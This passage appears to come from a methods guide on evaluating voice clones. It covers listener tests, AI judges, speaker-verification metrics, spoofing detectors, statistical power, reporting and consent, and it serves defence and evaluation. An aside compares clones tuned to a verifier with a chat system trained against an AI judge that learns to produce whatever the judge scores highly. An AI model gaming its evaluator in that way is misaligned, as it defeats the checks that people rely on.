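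None of these experiments played the voices over a real phone line. A phone line removes part of the sound, which could hide a clone's flaws. It could also hide the details by which Tom would recognise Helen, and it is hard to predict which effect would be larger. An evaluator can measure this by sending every recording through the same line, including the genuine ones and those of other speakers. Cleaning up only the clones, or adding phone noise only to them, would give listeners a cue unrelated to the voice.

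These tests also don't cover live calls. *Can You Tell It's AI?* used scripts from scam calls, but its listeners heard only recorded openings of 10 to 15 seconds, in commercial voices that didn't imitate any specific person. A listener who can interrupt may catch a clone that would fool them in a recording. But as Barrington and colleagues note, people in a test give the voice their full attention, which they may not do on an ordinary call.

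### Similarity ratings

Developers often ask listeners to rate how similar two voices sound, for example on a scale from 1 to 5, and publish the average. The Voice Conversion Challenge, a series of contests for systems that change one voice into another, collected 29,760 ratings on a four-point scale in 2020. Ratings are cheap to collect and can reveal small improvements that a yes/no question would miss.

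A similarity rating measures how alike two voices sound, not whether listeners would mistake one for the other. A speaker's sister might score 4 out of 5 with people who would never confuse the two. An average can also hide differences between listeners. If every listener gives one clone a 3 or a 4, while half give another clone a 5 and half give it a 2, both could average 3.5. A fraudster would probably prefer the second clone, because half of its listeners hear a near-perfect match.

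Like yes/no answers, ratings also shift with the other clips people hear. In the experiments by Lavan and colleagues, listeners rated the same 40 human recordings an average of 64.0 out of 100 for realness when they were mixed with generic AI voices, and 57.6 when they were mixed with clones. So a developer who compares this month's rating with last month's may be measuring a change in the other clips. Ratings can also diverge from accuracy, as they did for familiar voices in the pilot by Zhou and colleagues.

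An evaluator who uses ratings should include genuine pairs and pairs of different speakers in the same session, and report where the clone's ratings fall between them. Labeling the points on the scale also helps. In a small additional test, Tang and Groh used four answers from "definitely different" to "definitely the same", which they could also convert into a yes/no result.

### AI models as listeners

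An AI model that processes audio could judge thousands of clips overnight. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested whether such models can replace human judges in a Turing test for speech. They recorded people talking to nine AI systems that converse aloud, and added conversations between people and scripted dialogues read by speech synthesisers. In an online game, 397 players made 2,968 judgments about whether the second speaker in a conversation was human. The players took the conversational systems for human in only 7% to 31% of cases, depending on the system and language.

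Nine AI models then did the same task and averaged 45% accuracy, compared with 73% for people. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63%. But 288 of the 430 test conversations contained machine speech, so a judge that always answered "machine" would have scored 67%, more than any of the nine models. The table gives d-primes calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Machine speech called machine | Human speech called machine | Accuracy | d-prime |
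|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74% | 30% | 73% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 42% | 63% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 4% | 41% | 0.7 |
| Always "machine" | 100% | 100% | 67% | 0 |

Gemini was far more accurate than OpenAI's GPT-4o, but their d-primes are about equal. GPT-4o scored badly mainly because it answered "human" to almost everything. This bias doesn't fully explain its errors, because it flagged only one of the 144 synthesised dialogues, a lower rate than it wrongly flagged real people. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but an evaluator would need to test that before relying on them.

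Li and colleagues also trained their own judge model on human ratings of qualities such as rhythm, emotion and hesitation. Its 96% accuracy makes it a good detector but a poor substitute for listeners, because it detects machine speech that people miss. People took 36% of the synthesised dialogues for human, while the model classified only 7% as human. A developer who used it to estimate how many people a voice would fool would get a figure about five times too low.

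An AI judge can replace listeners only if it makes the same mistakes they do on the same clips. To check this, an evaluator can have people judge a random sample of the clips and compare their answers with the AI's, separately for real and artificial voices. A judge that passed this check on Li and colleagues' task could replace listeners in testing whether a voice sounds human, but not whether it sounds like Helen's.

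## Using speaker verification as a measure

Evaluators can measure how closely a voice clone matches its target using the same speaker verification software that banks use. The scores are easy to calculate, but they depend heavily on settings and recording conditions that published results often leave out.

### From recordings to a decision

Verification has four steps:

1. Helen enrols by making one or more recordings that the operator knows are hers.
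2. A neural network called an encoder turns each recording into a speaker embedding, usually a list of a few hundred numbers. The operator can average the embeddings of several recordings.
3. When a new recording arrives, the encoder turns it into an embedding too, and the software calculates how similar the two embeddings are.
4. The software accepts the recording as Helen's if the similarity is above a threshold.

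The usual measure is cosine similarity. The software multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by the lengths of both lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the short embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each list has a length of 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. The result always lies between −1 and 1 and is not a probability, so 0.96 doesn't mean the speaker is 96% likely to be Helen.

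### Why strangers are the wrong test

Developers usually summarise a verifier's errors with the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the rate of falsely accepting other people equals the rate of falsely rejecting the target.

The equal error rate (EER) is normally calculated from recordings of real people, most of whom are not trying to sound like anyone else. In the invented results below, the speaker verification software is good at telling people apart but accepts most voice clones.

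| Recording compared with the target's enrolment | Trials | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| The target | 1,000 | 980 | 98% |
| A clone of the target | 200 | 170 | 85% |

At this threshold, the software accepts 1% of other speakers and rejects 2% of genuine trials, so its EER is between 1% and 2%. The EER calculation doesn't include clones, so the result would be the same if the software had accepted five of the 200 clones instead of 170, and a developer could truthfully advertise it in either case. The evaluator has to test clones separately and report their acceptance rate, along with the rates for genuine recordings and other speakers at the same threshold.

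Some researchers calculate an EER for the clones instead. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The software scores pairs of genuine recordings of the target, and pairs made up of a genuine recording and a clone. The clone EER is the error rate at the threshold where the software rejects genuine pairs as often as it accepts pairs with a clone. If pairs with a clone always score lower than genuine pairs, some threshold separates them perfectly and the clone EER is 0%. If the two sets of scores are indistinguishable, no threshold does better than chance and the clone EER is 50%.

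A bank therefore wants a low EER, while a high clone EER means the cloning system has done well. The clone EER can even exceed 50% if clones tend to score higher than the target's own recordings. This needn't mean the clone is more like Helen than she is, because her voice varies from day to day and a clone made from one recording may resemble that recording more closely than her voicemail from the following week does.

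Clones can have a fairly low clone EER and still pass the bank's check. If the scores in the invented example follow normal curves of equal width, the 98% and 85% acceptance rates imply a clone EER of about 31%. The software can often tell these clones from the real person, but the bank has set its threshold low enough to accept a customer with a cold, so most of the clones pass.

### Recent tests with clones

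*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter threshold, at which the software should accept only 0.01% of other speakers. It tests clones of 50 Mandarin speakers' voices, made with three openly available systems from 20 minutes of each person's speech. The software accepted 43.1% of the clones from a voice converter, which changes one person's speech into another's voice, and 56.2% and 82.7% of those from two text-to-speech systems.

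The average similarity of the clones ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, while genuine pairs typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. But Hong and colleagues don't report how many genuine recordings passed at their threshold. If 15% of them failed, the best clones would have passed almost as often as the real people. Hong and colleagues also write in the abstract that clones can easily bypass commercial systems, but they tested the clones on ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used research model that they had trained themselves. The result is a good reason to test a bank's system, but it doesn't show how often that system would accept a clone.

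The choice of threshold can change the result as much as the choice of cloning system. *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026) reports one verifier's acceptance rates for synthetic voices made to match particular people. With the threshold set at its EER of 1.0%, the verifier accepted 51.7% of these voices. With a threshold that let through 5% of other speakers, it accepted 89.1% of the same voices. The acceptance rate for a control set of stock voices that didn't imitate the targets rose only from 1.4% to 2.7%. An acceptance rate for clones is therefore hard to interpret without the rate at which the verifier accepts other speakers at the same threshold.

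An average similarity score leaves out the threshold. *RVCBench* (2026), a set of tests for cloning systems, reports both the average score and the share of clones that the verifier accepts. Reporting both is better than reporting either alone, although both come from a single encoder.

*InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta et al., 2026) compared 12 encoders. The seven trained to recognise speakers had average equal error rates of 10% to 18% across 17 experiments, many of which used deliberately difficult recordings. The other five, general speech models without that training, averaged 33% to 42%.

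In the text-to-speech experiment, the 12 encoders' average EER was 24% for real speech, about 43% for one synthesis system and 53% for another. In a similar experiment on voice conversion, the EER was 36% for one converter and 23% for another, and again 24% for real speech.

The 53% seems to show that clones scored slightly higher than the real people. However, Kamel and colleagues don't list the pairs behind these figures, and the labels in their tables would also fit a test in which the software had to match each clone with its own target and not with somebody else. On that test, 53% would mean that the software couldn't recognise the target in the clone at all, so the same number could come from an excellent imitation or a useless one. Kamel and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about vulnerability before verifying how the synthesis experiments were run. An evaluator can avoid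 this ambiguity by stating which pairs counted as matches and which as non-matches.

### Choosing an encoder

The encoder that is best at telling people apart may not be the best at measuring how similar two voices sound. In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained encoders in 35 ways, combining five network set-ups with seven training methods. They compared each encoder's scores with listeners' ratings of how similar two different people sounded. An encoder's EER had almost no correlation (+0.07) with how well its scores agreed with those ratings.

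The training method mattered far more. One method teaches the network to assign each recording to one of 5,994 speakers, and another teaches it to match a recording with other recordings of the same speaker. With the same network, both methods produced an EER of 1.47%. But scores from the first method correlated with the listeners' ratings at only 0.11, compared with 0.41 for the second.

Chen and colleagues trace the difference to the number of independent dimensions along which an encoder separates speakers. Encoders that used many dimensions agreed less with listeners, who seem to judge similarity by only a few. When the researchers limited one encoder to three numbers per voice, its correlation with listeners' judgments rose from 0.08 to 0.74. Encoders with so few dimensions had EERs of 13% or more, which is too high for a bank to use them to verify customers.

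The study shows that a low EER is a poor reason for choosing an encoder. It doesn't show which encoder best predicts whether listeners will accept a clone, because each pair had only about two ratings and all the recordings were of real people. To find out whether a clone would get past a particular bank's speaker verification, the evaluator needs that bank's own encoder and threshold. Before using an encoder in place of listeners, the evaluator should check that it agrees with real listeners on a sample of the clones.

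Even this check can make an encoder look better than it is. Chen and colleagues left out pairs of recordings by the same speaker because including them makes agreement too easy. A rule that gives every same-speaker pair a 1 and every other pair a 0, without using the audio, has a correlation of 0.715 with the ratings.

Encoders also miss some of what makes a voice recognisable. Carbonneau and colleagues tried to predict features of speech from the embeddings of seven encoders. The embeddings contained a lot of information about average pitch and voice quality but little about speaking rate, rhythm or changes in pitch. A clone with Helen's tone but somebody else's rhythm could therefore score high, though a colleague who hears her every week might notice the difference. The researchers propose measuring rhythm separately, by comparing how long each type of sound lasts in the real and cloned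 voices.

Similarity scores can also mislead when the cloning system and the test use the same kind of encoder. Some synthesis systems use a speaker embedding to specify the target voice, and developers can also tune a system to raise its similarity score. The clone may then match the features of the voice that the encoder measures but miss others, much as a chat system trained against an AI judge can learn to produce whatever that judge scores highly.

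Testing with several encoders helps. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) used several to test systems built on two common types of embedding. *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) used five to check that its findings about clones didn't depend on any one of them. Encoders trained the same way may make the same errors, so at least one should be trained differently. The evaluator should also ask the developer which encoders the cloning system has already used.

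### Short clips, noise and moods

Verification software makes more errors on shorter recordings. *Investigation of Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Models for Enhancing Short-Utterance Speaker Verification* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports ECAPA-TDNN's EER on real recordings of celebrities cut to different lengths: 2.05% for full recordings, 5.39% for two seconds, 12.82% for one second and 26.83% for half a second. If the test includes clips as short as "Hi, it's me", the software will have trouble recognising even the real Helen, so a low acceptance rate for her clone will be weak evidence that the clone is poor.

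A speaker's emotional state also affects verification accuracy. Kamel and colleagues found that the 12 encoders' average EER was 8% when comparing emotionally neutral recordings with each other, and 26% when comparing neutral recordings with fearful ones. The emotions were acted, but a clone that shouts about an emergency should still be compared with a recording of the target shouting, if one exists.

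The most troublesome differences are unrelated to the speaker. Carbonneau and colleagues took genuine recordings of 42 people, split or altered each person's recordings in various ways, and treated one set as synthetic. Because both sets came from the same person, the clone EER should always have been 50%.

| How the two sets differed | Average clone EER, lowest to highest of seven encoders |
|---|---|
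| Divided at random | 50% to 51% |
| Shorter recordings against longer ones | 30% to 39% |
| Clean against moderately noisy | 15% to 38% |
| Clean against noise as loud as the speech | 1% to 10% |
| Original against a filtered version with less treble | 1% to 44% |
| The same filtered version after correcting its tone | 45% to 50% |

A perfect clone could score about 34% just because its clips were shorter than the genuine ones. Cloning systems also sometimes produce clearer sound than the home recordings they learned from, and that difference could lower its score too.

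Carbonneau and colleagues recommend having the clone read the same sentences as the target, which makes the clips similar in length, and measuring the noise in both sets of clips. They also suggest adjusting the clone's balance of bass and treble to match the genuine recordings. That adjustment suits a test of whether two voices are alike. A test of whether a bank would accept the clone is better done without it, sending both voices through the same phone line, because a bank will judge the call as it arrives.

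It also makes sense to repeat their random split before testing any clones. If two random halves of Helen's genuine recordings don't produce a clone EER close to 50%, something is wrong with the test.

### Adding spoofing detection

A verifier that accepts 85% of clones may still be part of a secure system if other software recognises them as synthetic. But spoofing detectors work best on the kinds of fakes they were trained on. Hong and colleagues trained a detector on clones from their three systems. Its errors are accepting fakes and rejecting real recordings. Its EER was 0.83% on new speakers cloned by the same systems, but 24.84% on speech from eight other systems.

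The second test had only 326 recordings, and most of the fakes came from closed systems or public demonstrations. Developers tend to demonstrate their best work, but a few flattering samples can't explain a thirtyfold increase. Adding moderate noise also raised the first EER from 0.83% to 16.24%, though training the detector on noisy speech reduced it to 2.55%.

ASVspoof is a series of competitions in which teams test their software on the same collection of real and fake speech. The fifth, ASVspoof 5, has one track for spoofing detection alone and another for systems that must also verify the speaker. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) reports that ASVspoof 5's final test contains 138,688 real recordings and 542,086 fakes from 16 kinds of attack, including some designed to mislead the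 software. The organisers also compressed recordings in various ways, as phone networks do.

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 53 teams. Many systems did well overall but did worse on deliberately misleading attacks and on speech compressed by neural networks. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* notes that the crowdsourced recordings in the ASVspoof 5 collection can have unreliable labels, and that some details of the attacks remain undisclosed, which makes results harder to reproduce.

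An EER balances only two errors, but a combined system can make three: it can reject the target, accept another person or accept a fake. The architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF) adds up all three, giving each a weight that depends on how costly the error is and how often the opportunity for it arises. Kurnaz and colleagues assume that 90% of callers are genuine, 5% are other people and 5% are fakes. They set the costs of the three errors at 1, 10 and 20. Multiplying each cost by its share gives this formula:

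a-DCF = 0.9 × share of genuine callers rejected + 0.5 × share of other people accepted + 1.0 × share of fakes accepted

A lower cost is better. For the verifier in the invented example, the cost is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.01 + 1.0 × 0.85, or about 0.87. Rejecting every caller would score 0.90, so under these assumptions the verifier is hardly better than that. If the bank adds a spoofing detector and the system then accepts only 5% of clones, rejects 6% of genuine callers, and still accepts 1% of other people, the cost falls to about 0.11. The weights are judgments, though. A bank that sees one clone in every 10,000 calls would reasonably give clones less weight, and might decide that the detector isn't worth locking out more customers.

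Kurnaz and colleagues' best single system scored 0.196 on ASVspoof 5, while a leading competition entry that combined 12 systems scored 0.0756. Both figures are minimum costs, meaning the researchers picked the best threshold after seeing the test results. When Kurnaz and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance, as a bank must, their score worsened slightly to 0.210.

An average over 16 attacks also hides large differences. For that single system, the EER between genuine callers and fakes ranged from 1.0% for one attack to 24.2% for another. Both attacks used the same broad type of cloning system, which reads text aloud in a new voice based on a short sample. The type of cloning system therefore isn't enough to predict how detectable its clones will be.

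The result also depends on which verification system is used. In the WildSpoof Challenge, some teams produce speech in the voices of particular people and others build systems to verify speakers and reject fakes (Wu, Jung and colleagues, 2025, *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan*). *Natural Yet Challenging to Detect* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that scored a-DCFs of 0.16, 0.52 and 0.26 against three of these systems. A higher a-DCF means the system did worse at verifying speakers and rejecting fakes, which is better for the cloning team. These scores were the highest of any entry, but if the evaluator had used only the first system, the same clones would have looked fairly easy to stop.

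### How much evidence a match provides

A bank needs a decision, but a court or investigator needs to know how strongly a recording supports one explanation over another. Forensic scientists express this as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each explanation. For a high similarity score to be strong evidence that Helen spoke, such scores must be common when she speaks and rare when other people do.

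Suppose a disputed voicemail has a similarity score of about 0.70 against Helen's known recordings. The examiner finds out how often pairs of recordings score close to 0.70 in each of these situations. The results here are invented.

| Who left the voicemail | Share of pairs scoring about 0.70 | Likelihood ratio in favour of Helen |
|---|---|---|
| Helen | 20% | |
| Another employee, chosen at random | 0.2% | 100 |
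| Another woman of Helen's age and accent | 2% | 10 |
| A clone of Helen | 16% | 1.25 |

The score is the same in every row, but the strength of the evidence depends on the alternative. If everyone agrees that the speaker was a woman with Helen's accent, comparing her with all employees would overstate the strength of the evidence tenfold. The examiner must therefore choose a relevant population and collect recordings from it, ideally ones made in similar conditions.

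A likelihood ratio of 10 also doesn't mean the odds are ten to one that Helen spoke. If she is one of 50 women who were equally likely to have left the message, the odds before hearing it are 1 to 49. Multiplying by 10 gives 10 to 49, or a probability of about 17%.

Similar voices can cause false accusations even when the software works as designed. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) tested whether software could identify which professional voice actor a clone had copied. With ECAPA-TDNN, 12% to 19% of the clones matched an innocent actor with a score above the threshold. Someone who searches a large collection of voices for the closest match to a clone will usually find a good match, even if the right person is not in the collection.

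Examiners have to convert cosine similarities into likelihood ratios, a step called calibration. A common method sets the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to a + b × similarity, and chooses a and b using pairs of recordings whose speakers are known. A measure called Cllr then scores the converted values, with the heaviest penalties for strong evidence favouring the wrong explanation. A perfect score is 0, and software that always gave a ratio of 1, meaning no evidence either way, would score 1.

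Kurnaz and colleagues report that calibration improved the Cllr of their speaker scores only from 0.86 to 0.83, which they attribute to the scores already being fairly well calibrated. That seems too generous, because a Cllr of 0.83 is not much better than reporting no evidence at all. A cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so if someone treats it as the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the ratio can't exceed about 2.7. The same system separated speakers reasonably well, with an EER of 8%, so software can put pairs in roughly the right order and still badly misstate the strength of the evidence.

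The clone is the hardest alternative to deal with. In the invented case, a ratio of 1.25 means the similarity score hardly helps to decide between Helen and a clone of her, even if it separates her well from other women. A spoofing detector can supply a second likelihood ratio, comparing real speech with fakes, and calibration improved the Cllr of Kurnaz and colleagues' detector from 7.08 to 0.37. But the reliability of that ratio depends on the fakes used to calibrate it. If the detector makes many more errors on an unfamiliar cloning system, as happened for Hong and colleagues, it may report strong evidence that a new kind of clone is really Helen.

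## Sample size, uncertainty and reporting

Helen has a limited number of colleagues and testing each one takes time, so an evaluator needs to work out in advance how many answers they need to support their claim. Showing that judges can tell the imitation from the target requires a different calculation from showing that they can't.

### Showing that judges can tell the difference

Suppose judges hear Helen and her clone and choose the real one, and the evaluator wants to find out if they are right 60% of the time instead of the 50% expected from guessing. A study's power is its chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, describe as a compromise between certainty and cost. If the evaluator also accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when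 the judges are only guessing, the number of independent choices needed is:

((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 194

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The square roots measure how much single answers vary when the true rate is 50% or 60%, and 0.1 is the difference between those rates. Because the formula squares that difference, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many choices.

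A smaller study may well miss a real difference. Kaye and Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, advise US judges to treat a non-significant result from a low-power study as "inconclusive rather than negative". But Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, estimate that in 76% to 85% of the psychology articles that discussed a non-significant result, researchers took it to mean there was no effect.

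### Showing that they can't

A developer who wants to claim that a clone is indistinguishable from Helen needs a different test. No study can show that judges are right exactly 50% of the time, but a large enough one can show that the rate is close to 50%. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain the usual method, equivalence testing, in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*. The evaluator first decides how far the rate can be from 50% before the difference matters, for example 10 percentage points. After the study, the evaluator calculates a 90% interval for the true rate and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies between 40% and 60%. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two tests, one against each limit, each with a 5% risk of error.

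If the judges really are guessing, a study with 80% power needs this many independent choices:

((1.645 + 1.28) × 0.5 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 214

With 214 choices, the clone passes if judges are right between 98 and 116 times. A true accuracy of 55% is still within the limits, but the study needs about 600 choices to show that.

| Difference from 50% | Choices needed to detect it | Choices needed to rule it out, if judges are guessing |
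|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 783 | 856 |
| 10 points | 194 | 214 |
| 20 points | 47 | 54 |

A very large study can show both that judges can tell the voices apart and that they do only slightly better than chance, as when they are right in 54% of 2,000 independent choices.

The limits need a justification. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting them before the study, because afterwards it is easy to choose limits that the result satisfies. Tomek and colleagues give an example from pharmacology, where two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90% interval for a ratio comparing them lies between 0.80 and 1.25. There is no similar agreed standard for impersonation. Ten points may be reasonable for a single voicemail but too generous for a long exchange, where a judge can combine several impressions. A judge who classifies 60% of single clips correctly will be right about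 75% of the time when following the majority of 11 independent impressions.

### When one judge gives many answers

These calculations treat every choice as independent, but evaluators usually ask each judge for several. Some judges are more perceptive or more suspicious than others, so two answers from one judge tend to be more alike than answers from two different judges. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a guide to experiments on groups of students, gives a formula for the effect on sample size:

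Design effect = 1 + correlation × (answers per judge − 1)

Suppose 30 judges give 20 answers each, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same judge. The design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.9, so the 600 answers carry as much information as about 207 independent ones (600 ÷ 2.9). These are just enough to detect the 60% rate but slightly too few for the equivalence test. The guide reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, but an evaluator should estimate the correlation from a pilot.

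Adding judges helps much more than collecting more answers from each one. If 100 judges gave six answers each, the same total of 600 answers would be equivalent to 400 independent answers. If the original 30 judges doubled their answers to 40 each, their 1,200 answers would be equivalent to only 245 independent ones, and further answers from them could never raise that figure above 300.

The formula applies to a single rate, such as how often judges accept a clone. When the same judges hear two systems, a suspicious judge lowers both scores, so part of the correlation cancels out in the comparison.

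### Why one target is not enough

Some people are easier to imitate than others, so a thousand judgments of one person's clone provide little evidence of how well the same system would clone someone else.

Frossard and Renaud (2019), in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, illustrate the problem with a deliberately silly experiment. Many laboratories each choose some pictures of landscapes and houses, and time how quickly people recognise the landscapes. They then compare the times for pictures whose files contain an odd number of bytes with the times for those with an even number. The number of bytes can't matter, but in any small set of pictures one group will happen to be slightly easier to recognise. With enough participants, almost every laboratory would find a significant difference, half of them in one direction and half in the other.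 Adding participants makes a false finding more likely, because it measures the chance difference between the pictures more precisely.

If an evaluator tested two equally good cloning services on different groups of ten people, then with enough judges, one service would almost certainly score higher because its ten people were easier to clone. Cloning the same people with both services removes most of this problem, although ten people are still a small sample.

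The table shows what happens when an evaluator divides 1,000 judgments, each by a different judge, among more targets. It assumes that the average pass rate is 50% and that targets' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

| Targets | Judgments of each | Margin of error for the average target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | ±30 points |
| 4 | 250 | ±15 points |
| 20 | 50 | ±7 points |
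| 100 | 10 | ±4 points |

An evaluator with one target couldn't tell that the margin was 30 points, because a single target gives no information about how much people differ. The usual formula would give a margin of 3 points, which is correct only for Helen.

AI evaluations in general have the same difficulty. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. The second estimate has a wider interval, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

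### An analysis that includes both

A mixed-effects model accounts for differences between judges and between targets in one analysis. Brysbaert and Debeer (2025), in *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, distinguish its two kinds of effect. Fixed effects come from what the researcher deliberately varies, such as whether a recording is real or cloned. Random effects come from other influences on the answers that the researcher has only sampled, such as the particular judges. As Frossard and Renaud explain, calling targets "random" means that the evaluator could have used others and wants the conclusion to cover them too. The evaluator doesn't need to have selected them randomly.

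If p is the probability that a judge accepts a recording as the target's, a suitable model is:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + J + T + (b + j + t) × C

C is 0 for a real recording and 1 for a clone. The left-hand side converts the probability to a scale with no upper or lower limit. The number a is the baseline for real recordings, and b is the average effect of replacing them with clones. J is how readily this judge accepts anything, and T is how readily judges accept this target. The terms j and t let the effect of cloning differ between judges and between targets. The software estimates a and b, and how widely J, T, j and t vary.

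For example, if a is 1.52 and b is −1.68, an average judge accepts an average target's real recordings 82% of the time and that target's clones 46%. If Helen's t is 0.5 and her T is zero, the same judge accepts her clone 58% of the time.

Leaving out j and t can make b look much more certain than it is. Frossard and Renaud describe a study of make-up preferences and hormone levels that its researchers retracted only because their model allowed for differences in overall level but not in the effect. With three or four targets, however, the software can't estimate t's variation reliably, so it is better to report each target separately and make no claim about other people.

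There is no simple formula for the power of such a study, so researchers estimate it by simulation. Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021) explain the method step by step in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*. The evaluator guesses a value for every parameter in the statistical model, simulates answers for a certain number of judges and targets, and analyses them as if they were real. The estimated power is the share of 1,000 such simulated studies that detect the effect. Brysbaert and Stevens warn that with too few stimuli (here, targets), the number of participants required rises towards infinity. They recommend at least 40 participants and 40 stimuli per condition for reaction-time experiments, but studies that collect yes/no answers about clones need their own simulation.

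### The thirty rounds again

In the all-human version of the Personal Imitation Game, judges picked the real friend in 17 of 30 rounds, giving an interval of 39% to 73% for the true rate. If the true rate were 60%, a 30-round study would have only an 18% chance of showing that judges beat guessing. For an 80% chance, the true rate would have to be 75%. The result also fails the equivalence test by a long way, because its 90% interval runs from 42% to 70%. It is therefore not good evidence either that friends can recognise each other in these chats or that they can't.

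Wellyanto and colleagues note that their interval treats the rounds as independent, although each group of three people played three rounds together. The groups' results imply a correlation of roughly 0.1 between rounds played by the same group, which would widen the interval only to about 38% to 74%. Ten groups are too few to estimate the correlation well, but the main weakness is the small number of rounds.

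The 30 rounds have one advantage over the AI version of the game. Everyone took a turn as the target, so the result covers 30 targets instead of one, though all of them came from social circles around one university.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

A developer can make many imitations and publish the best score, which raises the pass rate without improving the system. Suppose a developer makes 20 clones of Helen, each of which would fool 40% of listeners in the long run, and plays each one to a separate group of 25. Some groups will happen to contain more trusting people, and the highest of the 20 scores will be about 58% on average. Kaye and Stern compare this to tossing a coin. Ten heads in the first ten tosses would be strong evidence of a biased coin, but a run of ten heads somewhere in a few thousand tosses is likely even with a fair one.

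Playing the winning clone to new listeners solves the problem. In this example, its score would fall back to about 40%. If some clones really were better than others, part of the winner's lead would remain, and that part would be a real improvement.

Choosing the best attempt can be realistic, since a fraudster would do the same. The evaluator can copy this by choosing a clone before any judge hears it. They can also report how many attempts they made, because the best of 200 attempts doesn't show what somebody could do in five minutes.

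An evaluator who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result even if no real differences exist, so a report should list every comparison.

### What to report

The table lists what a reader needs in order to judge a result, with invented entries for the voicemail survey.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| System and date | Name and version of the cloning service; clips made on 3 and 4 November 2026 |
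| Material about the target | Four minutes of Helen's speech from recorded budget calls |
| Effort | Two hours' work by one person with no audio experience |
| Attempts | Twelve clones made, eleven discarded; chosen by ear before the survey |
| Judges | 900 employees in three random groups; 120 speak to Helen every week; 310 others declined or didn't reply |
| Warnings | None about AI before or during the questions |
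| Questions | Full wording, order and answer options, with the rules for coding answers |
| Controls | Clones of three unknown women of similar age and accent; a real recording of Helen |
| All error rates | 46% believed the clone was Helen and 14% believed the control was; 18% did not accept the real Helen |
| Results per target | One target, so no estimate for other people |

The date and version matter because developers often replace their models. Wellyanto and colleagues write that nobody can run their system again because Google has retired the model and they have destroyed the message archive. But they published the instructions they gave the model and described the target's effort, which included an hour writing a 2,400-word autobiography and about 20 minutes on a personality test, so readers can tell that the system had far more help than a stranger could easily get.

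The number of people who refused also matters. Diamond and colleagues describe a survey about the tasks workers did before their shifts. Interviewers approached workers as they arrived and did not record refusals. Those who came early had more time to do the tasks and to answer questions, so the survey may have exaggerated how long the tasks took. The exact wording of a questionnaire can reveal worse faults. A court excluded a survey of prison administrators because its questionnaire began by asking them to help defend the prison service in the lawsuit.

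Diamond and colleagues also recommend reporting whether respondents have taken part in similar surveys, because earlier participation may affect their answers. In an impersonation study, repeat participants may have learned to listen for AI. The evaluator should share the answers of people excluded for carelessness, and the reasons for excluding them, so that critics can check whether the exclusions changed the result.

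### Consent, debriefing and deletion

Helen's consent should cover more than the cloning. She needs to know what the clone will say, who will hear it, which company will store her recordings and when the evaluator will delete them. Her employer can't consent for her, and she should be able to withdraw without giving a reason.

Judges can't give fully informed consent to a study that depends on them not expecting an imitation. Wellyanto and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics board before hiding the AI from participants. A team member watched every AI session and could stop it if the system revealed private information, which never happened. Afterwards, the researchers read out a prepared explanation of the deception.

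When debriefing participants, evaluators should tell them which messages were fake and why the deception was necessary, and let them withdraw their answers. In a workplace survey, evaluators must also make sure nobody acts on a fake message before the debriefing. Early participants may warn their colleagues, so it helps to test everyone within a short period.

Employees who believed the clone may worry about their jobs. Diamond and colleagues point out that removing names may not protect people in a small workforce, where age, sex and ethnicity can be enough to identify somebody. If only ten people both release payments and work closely with Helen, the firm should receive only a combined result for them.

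When the study ends, the evaluator should delete the clone, the recordings used to make it and any copies that the cloning service holds. Deleting these makes the work harder for others to check, but the evaluator can keep the scripts, questions, code and anonymous answers. The evaluator should keep the test clips only if Helen agrees, because a fraudster could use a convincing recording of her asking for a payment.

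## Where the methods disagree and what they say about real deception

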